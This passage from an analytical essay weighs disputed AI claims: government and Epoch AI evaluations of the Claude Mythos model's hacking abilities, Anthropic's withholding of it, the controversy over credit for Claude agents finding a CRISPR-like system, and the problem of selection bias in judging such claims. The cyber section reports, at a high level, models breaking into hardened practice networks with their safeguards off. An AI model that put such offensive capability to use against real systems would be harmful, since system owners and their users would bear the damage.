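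The first outside check came from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that had been testing AI's hacking abilities since 2023. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found continued improvement on puzzle-like security challenges and significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks, and called the model "a step up". Quinn, reporting the same tests for a British technology site, emphasized that they could not show whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended systems, and wrote that the question was unsettled. Both accounts were accurate, so readers could be alarmed or reassured depending on which one they read.

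In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI gathered all the public evidence it could find. Skeptics had pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on a range of hacking benchmarks and had been released without catastrophe. Epoch AI assessed finding software flaws separately from turning them into working attacks. Mythos was well ahead of GPT-5.5 at turning flaws into attacks, and about seven months ahead of the trend, but its practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

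Project Glasswing gave participants both a newer model and much more money to spend on looking for flaws, so it was unclear how much of the increase in reported flaws came from the model. Suppose one team spends $1 million on an older model and finds 100 flaws, and another spends $10 million on a newer one and finds 800. The second team found eight times as many, but 20% fewer per dollar. That wouldn't prove the newer model was worse, because the easiest flaws are found first and later ones cost more to find. To compare the models, someone would have to test both on the same software with the same budget.

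The seven-month lead can also support either side. Mythos could do in April what the trend predicted for about November, which is a large jump for a single release. But a company that withheld such a model would expect comparable ones elsewhere before the end of the year, so defenders could gain a head start of only months.

Later tests by the AI Security Institute supported the concern about where the trend was heading. In April, Mythos Preview had been the first model to beat a small, weakly defended practice network. On December 1, 2026, the institute reported that two newer OpenAI models had broken through its hardest practice network in every completed run. That network was well hardened, but no defenders responded to the attacks, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models some extra access. The results don't show that Mythos could have done the same in April,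 but they make it hard to argue that the whole subject was a sales pitch.

It is harder to judge whether Anthropic needed to withhold the model. The critics were right that GPT-5.5 came out without a disaster, and that is some evidence that Anthropic was too cautious. But you would expect nothing much to happen either if there had never been any danger or if Project Glasswing had worked perfectly and companies had repaired their software in time.

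### Who discovered the CRISPR-like repeats

The gene-editing tool CRISPR began as a strange pattern of repeats that researchers noticed in the DNA of bacteria. On September 23, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude, "with only high-level direction from our scientists", had found another such pattern in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic named the system ART, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it a "Claude-led discovery" that might become a new way to edit genes.

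*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search by Claude agents for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. After receiving a written brief, the agents worked for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 sessions. One agent planned and ran each task, and a second reviewed it. Starting from a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins, they collected about 200,000 groups of these enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and wrote 19 reports for people to read.

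An agent found ART during a side investigation, when it was reading raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme and wrote that it could see repeats "by eye". Before reporting the find, it worked out how many repeats there were and checked whether they matched any known system or had already appeared in a published paper. Anthropic's scientists then found that the repeats were copied into short RNAs. In published data from one virus, these RNAs made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection, so the repeats probably have a function. But the scientists had not shown that the enzyme was active, let alone that it could edit a gene.

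News reports divided the credit differently. Reuters' *Anthropic Says Claude AI Helped Discover Novel Enzyme System* (2026) credits Claude with helping. SEJ's *Anthropic AI Is Teaching Itself Biology. Now It's Made Its First Discovery* (2026) credits the AI in its headline, but its summary says Anthropic's biologists "had used artificial intelligence" to identify the genes. The scientific paper, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, names the agents as the discoverers in its title but lists six people as its authors.

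Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) collected reactions from several outside biologists, who were interested but cautious. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR, called the work "genuinely intriguing". Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin said such systems were very good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts", and noted that four of the six authors were senior molecular biologists. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London thought the agents' independence was a real change, because they had taken a broad instruction and decided for themselves what mattered in the data.

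Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery was "essentially the same finding" as one he had already made (Hunt, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 2026). He had kept drafts of his dissertation and unpublished analyses in a private Claude account, but he did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and said he could not prove that it had. He thought it more likely that people had supplied more knowledge and direction than "autonomous" suggests. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

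The argument combines several questions, including who noticed the repeats first and how Claude found them. Even if Mestre was first, Claude could have found them without his help, since scientists often make the same discovery independently. If Mestre published his dated drafts, other biologists could compare them with Anthropic's paper and settle who was first, but they would not learn how Claude found the pattern.

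Yoon and colleagues offer better evidence on how it did. They report that session records show Claude recognizing the repeats directly in the DNA, and they identify signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This supports the claim that the agents worked unaided during those 21.5 hours. But people chose the family of enzymes, built the system in which the agents worked, read the 19 reports and ran the laboratory tests. Whether that amounts to "high-level direction" depends on how much of a discovery you attribute to knowing where to look.

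In October 2026 the function of ART was still unknown, and outsiders could not yet compare Mestre's drafts with Anthropic's work. The pattern was not in serious dispute, and Mestre's claim, if true, is a second observation of it. Anthropic had good grounds to say that its agents had noticed something interesting, much weaker grounds to claim to have been first, and none yet to say that the discovery would be useful for gene editing.

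### Comparing the cases

The disputes lasted longest when outsiders had the least access to the evidence. Bloom could refute Weil quickly because he knew what "open" meant on his own website, and the solutions GPT-5 had found were in published papers. Anyone could download the NANDA report and check the 95% figure by dividing 5 by 20, though few of the people who repeated it did. Only selected organizations could use Mythos, and a useful review took two months. Mestre's drafts are private. Early opinion about these last two cases therefore depended heavily on whether people trusted Anthropic, and neither trust nor distrust was a good substitute for evidence.

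A debunked claim was also a poor guide to what the next model could do. Weil's post showed that he had not checked what "open" meant. That was a fair reason to trust his next announcement less, but it was almost no help in predicting what OpenAI's models would be able to do seven months later. Olson treated the mistake as a sign of the company's direction and was soon wrong about mathematics. By September 2026, Scientific American was running Howlett's *The summer AI ate math*, a feature about machines overtaking the best mathematicians. People who had believed Weil were wrong about GPT-5 but later roughly right about its successors, for reasons unrelated to his post.

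True results can also mislead. The repeats that Claude found are real, but Anthropic's announcement encouraged people to think about gene editing before anyone knew what the repeats did. Skeptics made a similar mistake with the NANDA report. They took its sound finding that companies struggle to turn custom AI tools into profit and stretched it into a claim about nearly all business use of AI.

Doubters can avoid some of this confusion by naming a test in advance. Matt von Hippel, a physicist turned science writer, had heard some experts confidently predict superintelligence and others predict that AI would soon reach a limit, and he didn't know whom to believe. So he challenged AI companies to carry out a calculation in his old field, a nine-loop amplitude in a simplified theory of particles. Each additional loop makes the answer more precise and the computation much harder. He asked for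 a calculation rather than a new idea because nobody can tell how hard an idea is to find until someone has found it. Claude had done it a month later, according to *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026). Because he had chosen the task in advance, he could not easily dismiss it afterwards as trivial. However, his account appeared on the website of Anthropic, which makes Claude and would have had little reason to publish an account of a failure.

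The same selection problem affects these four cases, which are included because they were famous, disputed and had outcomes that could be discussed. A modest claim that was correct from the start would not have qualified, nor would a skeptic's quiet prediction that came true. Counting how often each side was right would therefore not give a valid error rate, and most of the cases don't have a single winner. Even if the four claims had been drawn at random and the skeptics had been wrong about two, their true error rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 7% to 93%.

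To estimate real rates, researchers would need a list that doesn't depend on what became famous, like the one Goldfarb and Kirsch used to study bubbles. They might collect every claim the leading companies' announcements made over a year about what their models can do, and every published prediction that the models would fail at a specific task, then check each one twelve months later.
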